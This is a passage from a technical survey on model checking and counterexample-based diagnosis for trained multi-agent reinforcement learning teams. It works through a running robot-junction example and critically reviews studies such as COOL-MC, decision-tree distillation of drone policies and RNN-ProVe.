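Suppose first that the limit is 0.5%. The labels "A takes priority" and "B goes, seeing nobody" are then the only critical pair, with probability 0.6%. C's behaviour plays no part in this counterexample, so retraining only C can't repair the team. Wimmer and colleagues make the same observation about programs, where at least one command in a critical set has to change because those commands are enough for the violation whatever the others do.

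With the actual limit of 0.8%, the smallest critical set contains all four labels. If we had used one label per robot, it would contain all three robots, and the operator would learn almost nothing from it. With one label per pair, it would contain only A–B and B–C, the same pairs we found from the traces. The usefulness of the set depends heavily on which labels the analyst chose beforehand.

This is a particular problem in a Dec-POMDP, where every agent acts at every step. While A and B collide, C is acting elsewhere. If the analyst labels C's action too, every transition has a label from every robot, and every critical set includes the whole team. The table avoids this by labelling only the two robots at the junction. That is easy to justify here, but in a task such as jointly carrying a package, deciding whose action mattered at a given step is already a large part of the diagnosis.

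Agents that share one neural network need different treatment, because retraining one changes them all. Wimmer and colleagues consider systems that contain several copies of one module, such as identical stations in a wireless network, where a repair should keep the copies identical. They give matching commands in all the copies the same label and set the label's weight to the number of copies. The same method would suit agents that share a neural network.

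### The optimisation problem and its cost

To find a smallest critical label set in a fixed chain, introduce a variable y_ℓ for each label, equal to 1 if the set includes ℓ and 0 if it does not. A second group of variables, p_s, holds lower estimates of the probability of reaching U from each state, and a third, q_ss′, holds the contribution of each transition. The task is to minimise Σ w_ℓ y_ℓ subject to these conditions:

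- p_start > λ.
- p_s = 1 for every unsafe state s.
- p_s ≤ Σ q_ss′ for every other state s, where the sum runs over its next states.
- q_ss′ ≤ P(s, s′) × p_s′ for every transition.
- q_ss′ ≤ y_ℓ for every label ℓ on that transition.

The last condition disables a transition if any of its labels is missing. The others restate the reachability equations as inequalities. Wimmer and colleagues also subtract a small multiple of p_start from the objective so that, among label sets of equal weight, the solver chooses the one with the most probable violation.

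All the conditions are linear, but each y_ℓ must be a whole number, so this is a mixed integer linear program. Such problems are hard in general. Wimmer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a critical label set exists within a given weight is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Calculating the collision probability, by contrast, only requires solving linear equations.

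They tested the method on standard PRISM models with a ten-minute limit. Many runs timed out, but the solver had nearly always found a critical set by then. They suspect that most of these sets were optimal or close to it, and that the solver spent the remaining time proving that no smaller set existed. A developer who only needs a counterexample to inspect could stop the solver early, though the counterexample might be slightly larger than necessary.

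The complexity result is less of an obstacle when the diagnosis is by agent. A team of ten with one label per agent has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 label sets, and the analyst can test every one by solving the reachability equations. Finer labels, such as one per state or one per observation and action, make the search much larger. The size of the chain remains a problem with either kind of label.

Testing a single label also takes little computation. If the recalculated probability is within the limit when only that label is removed, every critical set must contain it. This is true of all four of the robots' labels at the 0.8% limit.

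When several sets are critical, the analyst may want to see more than one. To find another, Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, exclude something the solver chose before by setting its y to 0, then solve the problem again. With a limit of 0.25%, the robots' first counterexample would be the A–B collision. Blocking "B goes, seeing nobody" would then produce the B–C collision, which, at 0.3%, also exceeds the limit. An engineer who saw only the first counterexample would fix B's sensor, and the team would still violate the limit.

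Ji and Filieri work with a single agent that is still learning, and they compute counterexamples on a simplified model built from its experience so far. This model may count some safe states as unsafe, so some of the counterexamples may be spurious. It never counts an unsafe state as safe if the agent has visited that state.

### When the environment or some agents are not fixed

So far chance has settled everything outside the policies. Often it doesn't. The robots may share their junctions with a machine from another manufacturer, or a dispatcher may decide who drives where. Nobody has a probability for those choices, so the guarantee should hold whatever they turn out to be. The model is then a Markov decision process, in which some states offer several actions, and the third reachability rule takes the worst case:

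x_s = max over actions c of Σ P(s, c, s′) x_s′.

The calculation also yields a strategy σ, which lists the action that achieves the maximum in each state. Wimmer and colleagues call it a scheduler. If the question is only whether the system ever reaches an unsafe state, σ needs no memory or randomness. Once the analyst fixes σ, the model is a Markov chain again, and the path search works as before. The counterexample now consists of σ, which settles the choices the model left open, and the traces or subsystem that show the violation under σ.

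Suppose A and B are trained and C is the other manufacturer's robot, free to go or wait. In the worst case, C always goes. It then collides every time it meets A or B, and the probability of a collision rises to 0.006 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.086. The B–C trace has probability 0.06, more than seven times the limit, so this time a single trace and the strategy "C always goes" are enough for a counterexample.

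The counterexample shows that A and B don't keep the guarantee by themselves, so the operator needs some assurance about how C will behave. It doesn't show that C will actually follow this strategy. C may not even be able to follow a strategy found this way, because the strategy can depend on anything in the state, including B's current sensor reading, which C cannot know. If several agents are free, the calculation also lets them coordinate as though they shared all their information. C could follow "always go" because it requires no information. For other strategies, the analyst has to check that the free agents could carry them out from their own observations, and treat the counterexample as spurious if they couldn't.

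### Compressing a strategy into a decision tree

A strategy lists an action for every state, and a list of half a million entries is too long for a person to understand. In *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015) compress such lists into decision trees. Each inner node tests a simple condition, such as whether a timer is above zero or whether the action is a particular command. Each leaf marks the action as good or bad, where "good" means helpful for reaching the failure.

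They begin with a strategy that comes close to the maximum probability and allows several actions in a state where more than one works equally well. They then measure how important each state is:

Imp(s) = probability of visiting s, given that the run reaches the unsafe states.

With the strategy "C always goes", for example, the meeting of B and C has importance 0.06 / 0.086 ≈ 0.70, and the meeting of A and C has importance 0.02 / 0.086 ≈ 0.23. States that never occur on the way to a failure have importance zero, so the tree can omit them.

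To estimate these values, Brázdil and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs that ended in the target states. They added a state's actions to the training data once for every run that visited the state, so that the important states would have the most weight in training. They then pruned the tree as far as they could while keeping the probability of failure within a relative 1% of the maximum.

The table compares the trees with plain lists and with binary decision diagrams, a standard compact format that tests one bit at a time.

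| System | States | Entries in list | Nodes in diagram | Nodes in tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading | 35,893 | 28,151 | 783 | 27 |
| Network address assignment | 89,586 | 60,463 | 409 | 7 |
| Mutual exclusion, largest version | about 10¹³ | 1,894 | 646 | 19 |

The last system did not fit into memory, so its strategy came from a method that explores only the states that appear relevant in simulations.

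In the address model, devices on a network choose their own addresses, and the failure is an unresolved address conflict. The seven-node tree shows that this can happen when a device detects the conflict too late. In a fourth system, the tree had a single node that marked every action as good, which means the system reached its target whatever choices it made. A tree like that would help diagnose a team's failure by showing that the open choices don't matter and that the fixed policies alone lead to the failure.

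The compression is impressive, but the case for readability is weaker because Brázdil and colleagues interpreted three of the trees themselves and did not test whether anyone else could. Compression also changes the strategy slightly, so the analyst should recalculate its failure probability. If compression lowers a collision probability of 0.010 by 1%, to 0.0099, the strategy still violates a limit of 0.008 but not one of 0.00995.

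### Why a small counterexample is not a cause

A minimal counterexample can include agents that did nothing wrong, so how often an agent appears is not a reliable guide to blame. B appears in both of the robots' traces, while A and C appear in one each, but B makes a mistake only in the first, where it fails to see A and drives when it should have waited. In the second, B has the right of way over C and does exactly what the convention requires.

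The label sets have the same weakness. "B takes priority" belongs to the smallest critical set at the 0.8% limit, and deleting it lowers the probability to 0.7%. But deleting a label only removes the affected transitions from the calculation, while a real robot that gives up its priority has to do something else. If B waited for C, both would stand still whenever C saw B, and the team would violate the guarantee that every robot gets through.

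A minimal counterexample can also hide part of a fault. If an unreliable sensor on C causes its collisions with both A and B, the smallest set of traces still leaves out the A–C collision because the total probability is already high enough without it. The algorithm selects traces by probability, regardless of whether they share a cause.

Brázdil and colleagues found a related difficulty in the mutual exclusion protocol, where two users must never access two resources at the same time. The tree pointed to a request command as a possible fault. Inspecting its code, they found that the scheduler sometimes wrongly granted a user access, but the violation occurred only later, when that user took another step and accessed the resource. They describe this as a common kind of bug, in which the command that triggers an error is not its cause. The tree narrowed the search, but a person still had to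 read the code and decide which step was wrong.

Wimmer and colleagues studied a protocol in which two processes reach agreement by flipping coins. They planted a fault that made the coin come up 0 with probability 0.8, which raised the chance that the protocol finished with all coins at 0 from 0.5556 to 0.9999. With a bound of 0.5 on that chance, the smallest critical set of commands left out the command that increases a shared counter. They took this as a hint that the coin flip was at fault, though they already knew it was. The unmodified protocol also violates the 0.5 bound, so the violation does not depend on the planted fault.

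To find out whether B's missed observation or A's failure to give way caused the collision, an engineer has to change one of them, keep the rest of the episode the same, and see whether the robots still collide. The counterexample provides the episodes worth testing this way.

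## Studies that model-check trained teams

Model checkers need a Markov chain, but a trained team is a set of neural networks. Four studies published between 2021 and 2026 deal with this in different ways. All four report probabilities or verdicts and none returns a failing trace, although standard path searches would work on most of their models.

### Checking a plan before training

In *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)*, El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021) studied three agents that collect six flags from rooms guarded by cameras and then head for a goal. Each time an agent passes a camera, it has a 5% to 21% chance of being caught, depending on the doorway and how well the agent hides. The task has about 15,000 states with one agent and about 820 million with three, because each added agent multiplies the number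 of joint states. This growth, called state explosion, is the main objection to model checking for teams.

They avoided it with an abstract Markov game. This is a smaller game that groups states in which the same relevant facts hold, such as which flags the team has collected and who has been caught. It also replaces single moves with options, which are courses of action that run until some condition ends them. The agents choose new options together once all of them have finished their current ones. If w_s is the weight of state s within its group, the probability that joint option **o** leads from group G to group G′ is

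P(G, **o**, G′) = Σ w_s P(s, **o**, s′),

where the sum runs over all s in G and all s′ in G′.

El Mqirmi and colleagues generated 1,000 joint plans for the abstract game and checked each with the model checker Storm. Agent 1 had to have less than a 15% chance of being caught, agents 2 and 3 less than 30%, and all three had to reach the goal with probability at least 80%. The researchers assumed the highest detection rates when checking the safety limits and the lowest when checking the performance targets. Only one plan met every requirement, and it gave agent 2 a 29.7% chance of being caught. The researchers did not examine how the other 999 failed.

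They then trained networks to follow this plan, with a shield that blocked any action departing from it. When they trained without the shield, agents departed from the plan in 61% of episodes.

The model checker therefore verified the plan, not the networks. Because the shield was off during testing, only the test results show whether the networks followed the plan. The networks met all the limits, and agent 2 was caught in 11.8% of episodes. But agent 3 reached the goal in 87.4% of episodes, below the 94.2% predicted from the plan. It was caught in 5.2%, so in about 7% it neither reached the goal nor was caught, presumably because it ran out of time.

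The abstract game was not designed to reveal that kind of failure. El Mqirmi and colleagues prove that the abstract game satisfies exactly the same guarantees as the original if, from every state in a group, the agents can reach the same other groups with the same probabilities. Any violation in one game is then also a violation in the other. The proof excludes guarantees with deadlines, such as ◇≤50, because the abstract game does not track how many steps an option takes.

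### Building only the states the team reaches

A trained team enters only a small fraction of its possible joint states, and a model checker can ignore the rest. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how COOL-MC does this. The tool builds the chain from the initial state by getting an action from the policy, adding only the states that this action can lead to, and repeating the process for each new state.

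Three robots that can each go or wait have eight joint actions in every state. A model of all possible policies must include all eight, while a model of one trained team includes only the one that the team chooses. The trained team's model still branches on chance events, but it has far fewer branches overall.

*Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) extended COOL-MC to cooperative teams by giving each network its own observation and combining their outputs into a joint action. The largest test was a job shop in which four agents each control a machine and must finish two jobs. Machines stall 10% of the time, and the episode ends if two machines take the same job at once or if one performs an operation out of order. Storm ran out of memory after 22 minutes on the full model, which has 10.3 million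 states and about 2 billion transitions, but the Markov chain induced by the trained team's policies had only about 11,600 states.

The team finished both jobs with a probability of 58%. Two machines took the same job in 22% of runs, an operation came out of order in 25%, and the money ran out in 0.4%. These errors add up to 47.4%, but only 42% of runs failed, so some runs must have had more than one error. The probabilities do not show which errors occur together or which machines make them, but a set of failing traces would.

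In another test, three trains had to reach their stations. The trained team succeeded with probability 0.99, and Storm calculated that no policy could do better. Comparing a team's result with the best possible one shows whether retraining could help. Here it could not, because the remaining 1% chance of failure comes from the task itself.

### Observation noise and denoisers

Gross, Schmidl and colleagues also checked what happens when an attacker tampers with the agents' observations. The attack shifts each number in an observation by 0.1, in whichever direction most increases the network's training loss:

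δᵢ(oᵢ) = oᵢ + 0.1 × sign(∇J),

where ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the observation. A denoiser is a second network that tries to restore the original observation before the agent sees it. Both simply change what the policy receives, so COOL-MC can include them whenever it asks for an action.

Under attack, the job shop's chance of running out of money rose from 0.4% to 10%, and the trains' chance of failing to arrive rose from 1% to 10%. Denoisers brought both back to their original values.

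Denoisers had the opposite effect on the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which agents around a table share forks. The team fails if two agents reach for the same fork or if anyone starves. The three trained agents never failed on clean observations and always failed under attack. With denoisers, they always failed even without an attack. Gross, Schmidl and colleagues conclude that denoisers do no harm in most cases, which is true of nine of the ten properties they checked. But a developer who had installed denoisers here as a precaution would have broken a working team. The 100% failure rate does not show which observation the denoiser got wrong. The original chain had only seven states, so an engineer could probably have read a failing trace in a few minutes.

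### Teams that take turns

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) covers games in which the agents act one after another. Its method adds a variable for whose turn it is and queries only that agent's network. In one of the games, three agents collect coins worth 100 points each on a 4 × 4 grid, and any collision ends the game. Two of the trained agents averaged more than 110 points, but model checking showed that 36% of games ended in a collision.

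The table compares results from both studies.

| Task and event | Agents | States in full model | States built | Probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop: all jobs finished | 4 | 10,331,493 | 11,629 | 58% | 141 min |
| Trains: all arrive | 3 | 217 | 11 | 99% | 7 s |
| Philosophers: failure | 3 | 190 | 7 | 0% | 1 s |
| Coin collection: collision | 3 | not given | 199 | 36% | 47 s |
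| Pokémon end game: agent 1 heals | 2 | 31,502,736 | 6,720 | 65% | 7 min |

The reduction is large, but the growth is still exponential in the number of agents. In the dining philosophers problem, COOL-MC had to go through all 2ⁿ joint actions of n agents in each state it built. It handled 18 agents, with 262,144 joint actions per state, and failed at 19, while checking the full model failed at 11.

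Turn-taking avoids this problem, and Gross checked more than 100 agents in a game where each repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. The chain for 100 agents had 100 states and 100 transitions, so each state had exactly one successor and the model was a single run without chance events. Analysis of a full Pokémon battle between only two agents did not finish within 24 hours. The amount of branching in the team's behaviour matters at least as much for model checking as the number of agents.

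COOL-MC can also miss failures when a policy chooses its actions at random, because it treats the policy as always taking the most likely action. If robot B always sees A but its policy still chooses "go" 5% of the time, COOL-MC would treat B as always waiting and would find no collisions between them. Both studies also use policies without memory, and the cooperative version requires that the agents' observations together reveal the full state. Many teams trained as Dec-POMDPs do not meet these conditions.

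### Turning drone policies into decision trees

The most ambitious of the four studies, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026), replaces the networks with decision trees. Farooq and Iqbal trained teams of drones to find three fixed targets on a 20 × 20 grid within 200 steps. At each step, a drone moves or stays put and sends one of 128 messages to the drones within eight cells.

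They recorded 100,000 decisions from 1,000 episodes and distilled each drone's network into a decision tree, which means they trained the tree to predict what the network would do. Fidelity, the share of new decisions on which tree and network agree, was 97.9% for five drones. The trees used 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, and these accounted for most of the improvement over the 78.2% fidelity of trees that used the raw observations. Each tree had about 1,800 decision nodes.

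An automatic translator then turned the trees into input for the PRISM model checker. Each leaf has a purity, the share of cases reaching it in which the predicted action is correct. The average purity was 0.94. In the model, a drone takes the predicted action with that probability and a random other action otherwise.

A joint model of five drones would be far too large, so Farooq and Iqbal checked collisions pair by pair and added the results:

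P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(i and j collide).

Five drones form 10 pairs and seven form 21. While PRISM checks one pair, the other drones move according to frequencies taken from another 1,000 recorded episodes. Adding up the pairs' collision probabilities can only overestimate the team's, because an episode in which two pairs collide is counted twice. With three drones, the joint model was small enough to check directly, and it gave a collision probability of 0.10%, compared with 0.12% from the pairs.

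The pairwise check took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven. The five-drone team met 16 of 18 guarantees, including all five safety guarantees. Its collision probability was 0.3%, below the 1% limit.

However, the error analysis does not support that result as strongly as Farooq and Iqbal suggest. They put the worst-case error at 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for 21 pairs, and state that the total would still be well below the 1% limit. But 1.68 points alone exceeds that limit. The true error is probably much smaller, because halving the recorded data changed the total by 0.08 points, not each pair. Even so, the evidence that seven drones are safe rests mainly on simulation, which gave a collision rate of 0.38%.

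The sum also becomes less useful as teams grow. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and if each pair collides in 0.03% of episodes, the sum is 1.35%. The check would then report a possible violation even if the true rate were below 1%.

### The two guarantees that failed

One failed guarantee, L4, required the drones to capture all the targets within 200 steps with probability at least 50%. With the trees, the probability was 43.8%. Farooq and Iqbal describe this as a performance limitation rather than a safety concern.

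But another guarantee, L3, required at least a 70% chance that the drones eventually capture three targets, and it passed. There are only three targets and no episode lasts longer than 200 steps, so L3 and L4 seem to describe the same event, whose probability cannot be both 43.8% and at least 70%. The team's reported success rate of 73.8% is consistent with L3. Distillation does not explain the discrepancy, since the original networks also scored only 48.2% on L4 in simulation. The most likely explanation is that the PRISM formula for L4 does not match its description. An engineer could settle this by checking whether all three targets were captured in one failing trace.

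The other failure was C6, the division-of-labour property, which required the drones to take on different roles with probability at least 75%. The trees reached 68.8%. Farooq and Iqbal found that the trees most often used distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in range for the relevant decisions. They conclude that the drones specialise opportunistically rather than by plan, and suggest adding features for assigned roles and retraining.

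That hypothesis is reasonable, but they did not test it. The formula only checks whether, at some point, one drone is more than twice as far from a target as another, which is a loose measure of teamwork. The trees also show what predicts a network's actions across many episodes, not what went wrong in the failed ones.

### Do the results hold for the original networks?

To find out, Farooq and Iqbal ran the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes and measured six of the 18 guarantees.

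| Guarantee | Limit | Trees | Networks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% ± 0.09 |
| Leaving the area | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% ± 0.26 |
| Keeping a safe distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% ± 0.29 |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% ± 0.25 |
| All targets captured (L4) | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% ± 0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% ± 0.68 |

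No verdict changes, but Farooq and Iqbal incorrectly state that the safety differences all lie within the 95% intervals. The differences for collisions and for leaving the area slightly exceed their intervals, and the difference for keeping a safe distance is about twice its interval (0.6 points against 0.29). The trees therefore behave measurably differently from the networks. They do worse on all six guarantees, so here they give a conservative estimate of the networks' performance.

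The random actions in the model probably explain part of this. Average purity is 0.94, so a drone in the model departs from its tree's prediction about 6% of the time, while tree and network disagree on only 2.1% of decisions. When Farooq and Iqbal removed the random actions, the collision probability fell to 0.25% and the other safety figures also moved closer to those of the networks.

For L4, the simulation confirms a real violation of whatever the formula tests, because even the top of the interval is below 50%. Nobody has checked C6, which was not among the six simulated. Its violation is probably real too, because the networks would have to score 6.2 points higher than the trees to satisfy it, and the largest difference in the table is 4.4 points.

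A mathematical guarantee of transfer would be better than six measurements. Farooq and Iqbal give one: if the trees disagree with the networks on a fraction ε of decisions, and episodes last H steps, then

p(networks) ≤ p(trees) + H × ε.

With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the right-hand side is about 4.2, which is useless as a bound on a probability because it exceeds 1. Guaranteeing a collision probability below 1% would require an ε of at most 0.0035%, a fidelity of 99.9965%.

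They report that only 7% of the disagreements occur when drones are within two cells of each other. However, the trees' error rate at this range could still be high, because such moments may be rare. If they account for 1% of all decisions, the trees get about 15% of them wrong (0.07 × 0.021 / 0.01).

### Replaying a counterexample on the real policies

The other main objection to these methods is that a simplified model can fail in ways the real team cannot. In the drone study, two other types of team used continuous signals instead of 128 fixed messages. Their trees' fidelity was only about 85%, and four or five guarantees failed instead of two. The additional failures may mean that these teams are worse, or only that the trees copy them poorly.

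If the model checker supplies a trace, an engineer can find out by replaying it:

1. Put the simulator in the first state of the trace.
2. Give each network its observation, and its memory if it has one.
3. Compare the networks' actions with those in the trace.
4. If they match, make the chance events turn out as in the trace and move on to the next step.

If the replay reaches the violation, the counterexample is genuine. If a network chooses a different action from the one in the trace, the trace is spurious, and the step where the actions differ shows where the model is wrong. Checking traces this way is harder with the pairwise drone models, because their traces would specify the moves of only two drones, and the real team might never produce the surroundings that the models generate from recorded frequencies.

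Suppose that B waits while A is at the junction and goes as soon as A has left, but the model merges these two situations into one state, "A is near". The model then contains a run in which B goes while A is near and they collide, which never happens in a real run. *Towards Abstraction in ASP with an Application on Reasoning about Agent Policies* (2018) explains that such false runs occur when the agent can reach some real state inside the merged one, but that state has no transition matching the next step of the trace. The remedy is to split "A is near" in two and run the model checker again. This loop is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, and *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) adapted it to probabilistic models. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar method for explaining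 policies to users, which updates its model of a team when a user's query fails.

Replaying single traces is not enough when the guarantee limits a probability. Suppose B overlooks its partner 3% of the time and C 5%. The real collision probability is 0.12 × 0.03 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.0076, which is within the limit of 0.008. If a cautious analyst merges all the meetings and applies the higher rate to each, the model gives 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.010, which exceeds the limit. Every collision in this counterexample can happen and would pass a replay, but their total probability is too high.

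The engineer therefore has to recalculate the total for the real system. The method in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement for POMDPs* (2017) adds up the real probabilities of all the paths in the counterexample and rejects the counterexample if the sum is within the limit. When the real probabilities are unknown, an engineer can estimate them from simulations with a statistical test, as in *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016). That method then refines the model at the transition whose probability is furthest from its estimate. For the robots, this would separate the meetings where B should wait from those where C should, and remove the false alarm.

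Each split makes the model larger, though. Ji and Filieri warn that repeated refinement can break it into so many pieces that computing counterexamples becomes infeasible, bringing back the state explosion that the simplification was meant to avoid. Their method replays counterexamples in simulation and stops when the real system cannot follow the next step.

### Violations that the model does not contain

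Replay can expose false alarms but not missed failures. If the simplified model lacks a real failure, the model checker reports success and produces no counterexample to replay.

This can happen even when fidelity is high. A tree that predicts B's action from the robots' true positions, instead of from what B sees, would learn that B waits whenever A is at the junction. In the original example this is wrong only when B misses A, in 0.6% of episodes, so the tree would look almost perfect. But the model would have no collisions between A and B, so the total would fall from 1.0% to 0.4%, and a team that violates its guarantee would pass the check.

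Farooq and Iqbal's random actions would help here. The tree's prediction would be right in 95% of such meetings, so B would go in the other 5% and the collisions would reappear in the model. But the model draws these errors independently at each step. If glare blinds B for ten steps in a row, B would still have a 95% chance of behaving correctly at each step in the model, which would greatly underestimate the danger.

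The safer approach is to use a model that includes everything the real team might do, although this produces more false alarms. Farooq and Iqbal propose replacing each estimated probability with a range and calculating the worst case. They have not yet done this, but they expect it to raise the drones' collision bound from 0.3% to about 0.8%, still below the limit, and to take two to three times as long. The ranges would come from recorded episodes, so they would hold with high confidence, not certainty, and only for drones that start from random positions, as in training.

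## Checking each agent against its own part of the guarantee

An analyst can avoid the state explosion of whole-team models by giving each agent a local property, a requirement on that agent's behaviour alone, and checking the agent's neural network against it. A violation then identifies a specific agent. However, the team may break its guarantee even if every agent satisfies its local property.

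### Finding an observation that triggers a forbidden action

A verification problem ⟨f, X, Y⟩ for one network consists of the policy network f, a region X of possible inputs, and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The network violates its property if f(x) is in Y for some x in X. That x is the counterexample, a concrete observation on which the agent chooses a forbidden action.

Marzari and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has an obstacle directly ahead. Its network scores three actions (forward, left and right), and the robot takes the one with the highest score. X contains the expected sensor readings and every reading within a fixed amount of noise of them, and Y contains every output in which "forward" has the highest score.

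For a smaller example, suppose robot B's sensor reports the strength of a partner's signal as a number x between 0 and 1, and B's network computes

m(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) − 0.1,

the score for waiting minus the score for going. B waits if m is positive. The local property is that B waits whenever x is at least 0.4.

One way to check this is to compute bounds on m for the whole interval at once. For x between 0.4 and 1, the first term lies between 0.4 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so m lies between −0.2 and 0.9. This range includes negative values, so it neither proves nor disproves the property. The true minimum is 0.3, and the computed bound is lower because the calculation treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. Verifiers deal with this by splitting the region. The same calculation shows that m is at least 0.1 for x between 0.4 and 0.7 and for x between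 0.7 and 1, which proves the property.

If the analyst extends the region to every x from 0 to 1, the property fails. The counterexample is x = 0.05, where the partner is so faint that m is −0.05 and B goes.

Other solvers encode the network and the forbidden outputs as logical constraints and search for x directly. Marzari and colleagues recommend these solvers for debugging because they return a concrete observation. The problem is NP-hard, though, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network, as it does with splitting regions.

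An engineer may also want to find every violating input instead of just one, to see whether the fault occurs at an isolated reading or across a large region, but this is even harder. On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe region, while a probabilistic method covered 90.5% of it in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

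Each of these methods examines a single decision. They do not show whether B ever receives the reading 0.05, or whether A is close enough to hit when B receives it.

### Policies with memory

An agent with memory can react differently to the same observation, depending on what it saw earlier. If B sees A one step before the junction and then loses sight of it, B should still wait, even though its current observation is "nobody here". The analyst therefore has to check the network's hidden state, which carries its memory, as well as the observation.

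Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend this check to cooperative teams. Let oᵢ be agent i's current observation and Hᵢ* its set of feasible hidden states, those that some real history could produce. They add a final layer to each network so that fᵢ(hᵢ, oᵢ) is positive exactly when the agent avoids the forbidden action. The team then violates its guarantee if and only if

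there is an agent i and a hidden state hᵢ in Hᵢ* with fᵢ(hᵢ, oᵢ) ≤ 0.

The analyst also measures how much of the feasible memory leads to a violation. For agent i, the violating set is Γᵢ = {h in Hᵢ* : fᵢ(h, oᵢ) ≤ 0}, and the certificate for the team is the volume of the worst agent's set, maxᵢ Vol(Γᵢ). Since each agent acts only on its own information, the analyst can check the agents separately and in parallel.

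Computing these volumes exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates them instead:

1. During training, record which hidden states occur in which environment states.
2. Train a classifier to predict whether a hidden state is feasible in a given state.
3. For the state of interest, draw random hidden states and keep those that the classifier accepts.
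4. Run the policy on each accepted hidden state and report the share that leads to a violation.

The error bound has three parts, ε = ê + ε_clf + ε_ver. Here ê is the classifier's error rate on held-out examples, ε_clf is the uncertainty in that rate, and ε_ver is the sampling error in step 4. The number N of accepted hidden states must satisfy

N ≥ ln(2/δ_ver) / (2ε_ver²),

where δ_ver is the permitted chance that the sampling error is larger than ε_ver. The same formula, with δ_clf and ε_clf, gives the number of held-out examples. For 99.9% confidence overall, with ê = 1% and the other two terms at 2% each, the analyst needs about 10,370 of each and gets a total error of five percentage points. Reducing the sampling error to 0.1 points would take about 4.1 million hidden states, so the method is poorly suited to rare violations, as Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge.

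### What the violation rates measure

Marzari and Marchesini tested 10 trained policies per task. In the navigation tasks, a single agent had to avoid obstacles on a grid. Only BoxPushing involved a team. Its two agents each saw only the cell in front of them and had to push a large box together. The property required both to choose "push" when they stood in front of the box. The table gives the results for a million sampled hidden states at 99% confidence.

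| Task | Agents | Exact solver | No classifier | RNN-ProVe | Error bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 1 | 1.44% | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.00 |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 1 | 13.01% | 21.24% | 13.37% | 1.05 |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 1 | timed out | 4.94% | 0.79% | 2.61 |
| BoxPushing, 10 × 10 | 2 | not run | not run | 1.18% | 1.76 |
| BoxPushing, 20 × 20 | 2 | not run | not run | 1.73% | 2.12 |

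On the 8 × 8 grid, the exact solver took about 18 minutes, while RNN-ProVe took 0.02 seconds. Without the classifier, infeasible hidden states raised the apparent violation rate on the smallest grid from about 1.4% to 24%.

The evidence for teams is much weaker. Nobody has compared the BoxPushing rates with an exact answer, and both error bounds are larger than the rates.

The bound also seems too optimistic. It limits the error as a share of all sampled hidden states, but the reported rates are shares of the accepted ones, which in navigation are only about an eighth of the total. Dividing by the smaller number magnifies the classifier's mistakes. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier's error rate was 1.64%. If it wrongly rejected that share of the million samples, and all 16,400 would have led to violations, the true rate would be about 12%, far outside the stated margin of 2.61 points. A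 worst-case bound should cover even this extreme case.

The method counts all feasible hidden states equally, so even an accurate rate does not measure the probability of a violation in play. If half of B's feasible hidden states at a junction contained no memory of A, B's violation rate would be 50%, even if B forgot A in only 5% of meetings. An operator therefore cannot compare the rate with the 0.8% limit on collisions.

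Taking the maximum over agents also hides how many of them fail. If five agents each have a failure rate of 1%, the certificate is 1%, the same as if only one had that rate and the other four never failed.

RNN-ProVe's main limitation for diagnosis is that it reports rates, not failing cases. It must find violating hidden states to calculate the rates, so it could easily return one with the agent and its observation. The engineer would then have to find a history that produces that hidden state. The finished team may have no such history, because the classifier also learns from suboptimal play during training. A hidden state that B reached only while A was still exploring can count as feasible even though A no longer behaves that way.

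The opposite mistake, rejecting hidden states that can occur, is more dangerous. If training never included ten steps of glare in a row, the classifier may reject the hidden states that such glare produces, and the rate would then exclude the violations they cause.

### When every agent passes and the team fails

The team formulation assumes that the guarantee is all the local properties combined, which is true of a speed limit for each robot but not of avoiding collisions.

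Suppose A's local rule is "go when you have priority" and B's is "go when you see nobody". A verifier proves that both networks always follow their rules. But when A has priority and B fails to see it, both robots follow their rules and collide. A better verifier would not help, because neither network has a counterexample to its own rule. This is a coordination failure as Gross and colleagues define it.

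Stricter local rules alone do not solve this. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) give a minimal example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the joint state (1, 1) is unsafe. Each agent sees only its own number. If the local rule allows any number that appears in at least one safe joint state, both agents may choose 1 and reach (1, 1). If it allows a number only when every joint state containing that number is safe, each agent may choose only 0, which also rules out the safe states (0, 1) and (1, 0).

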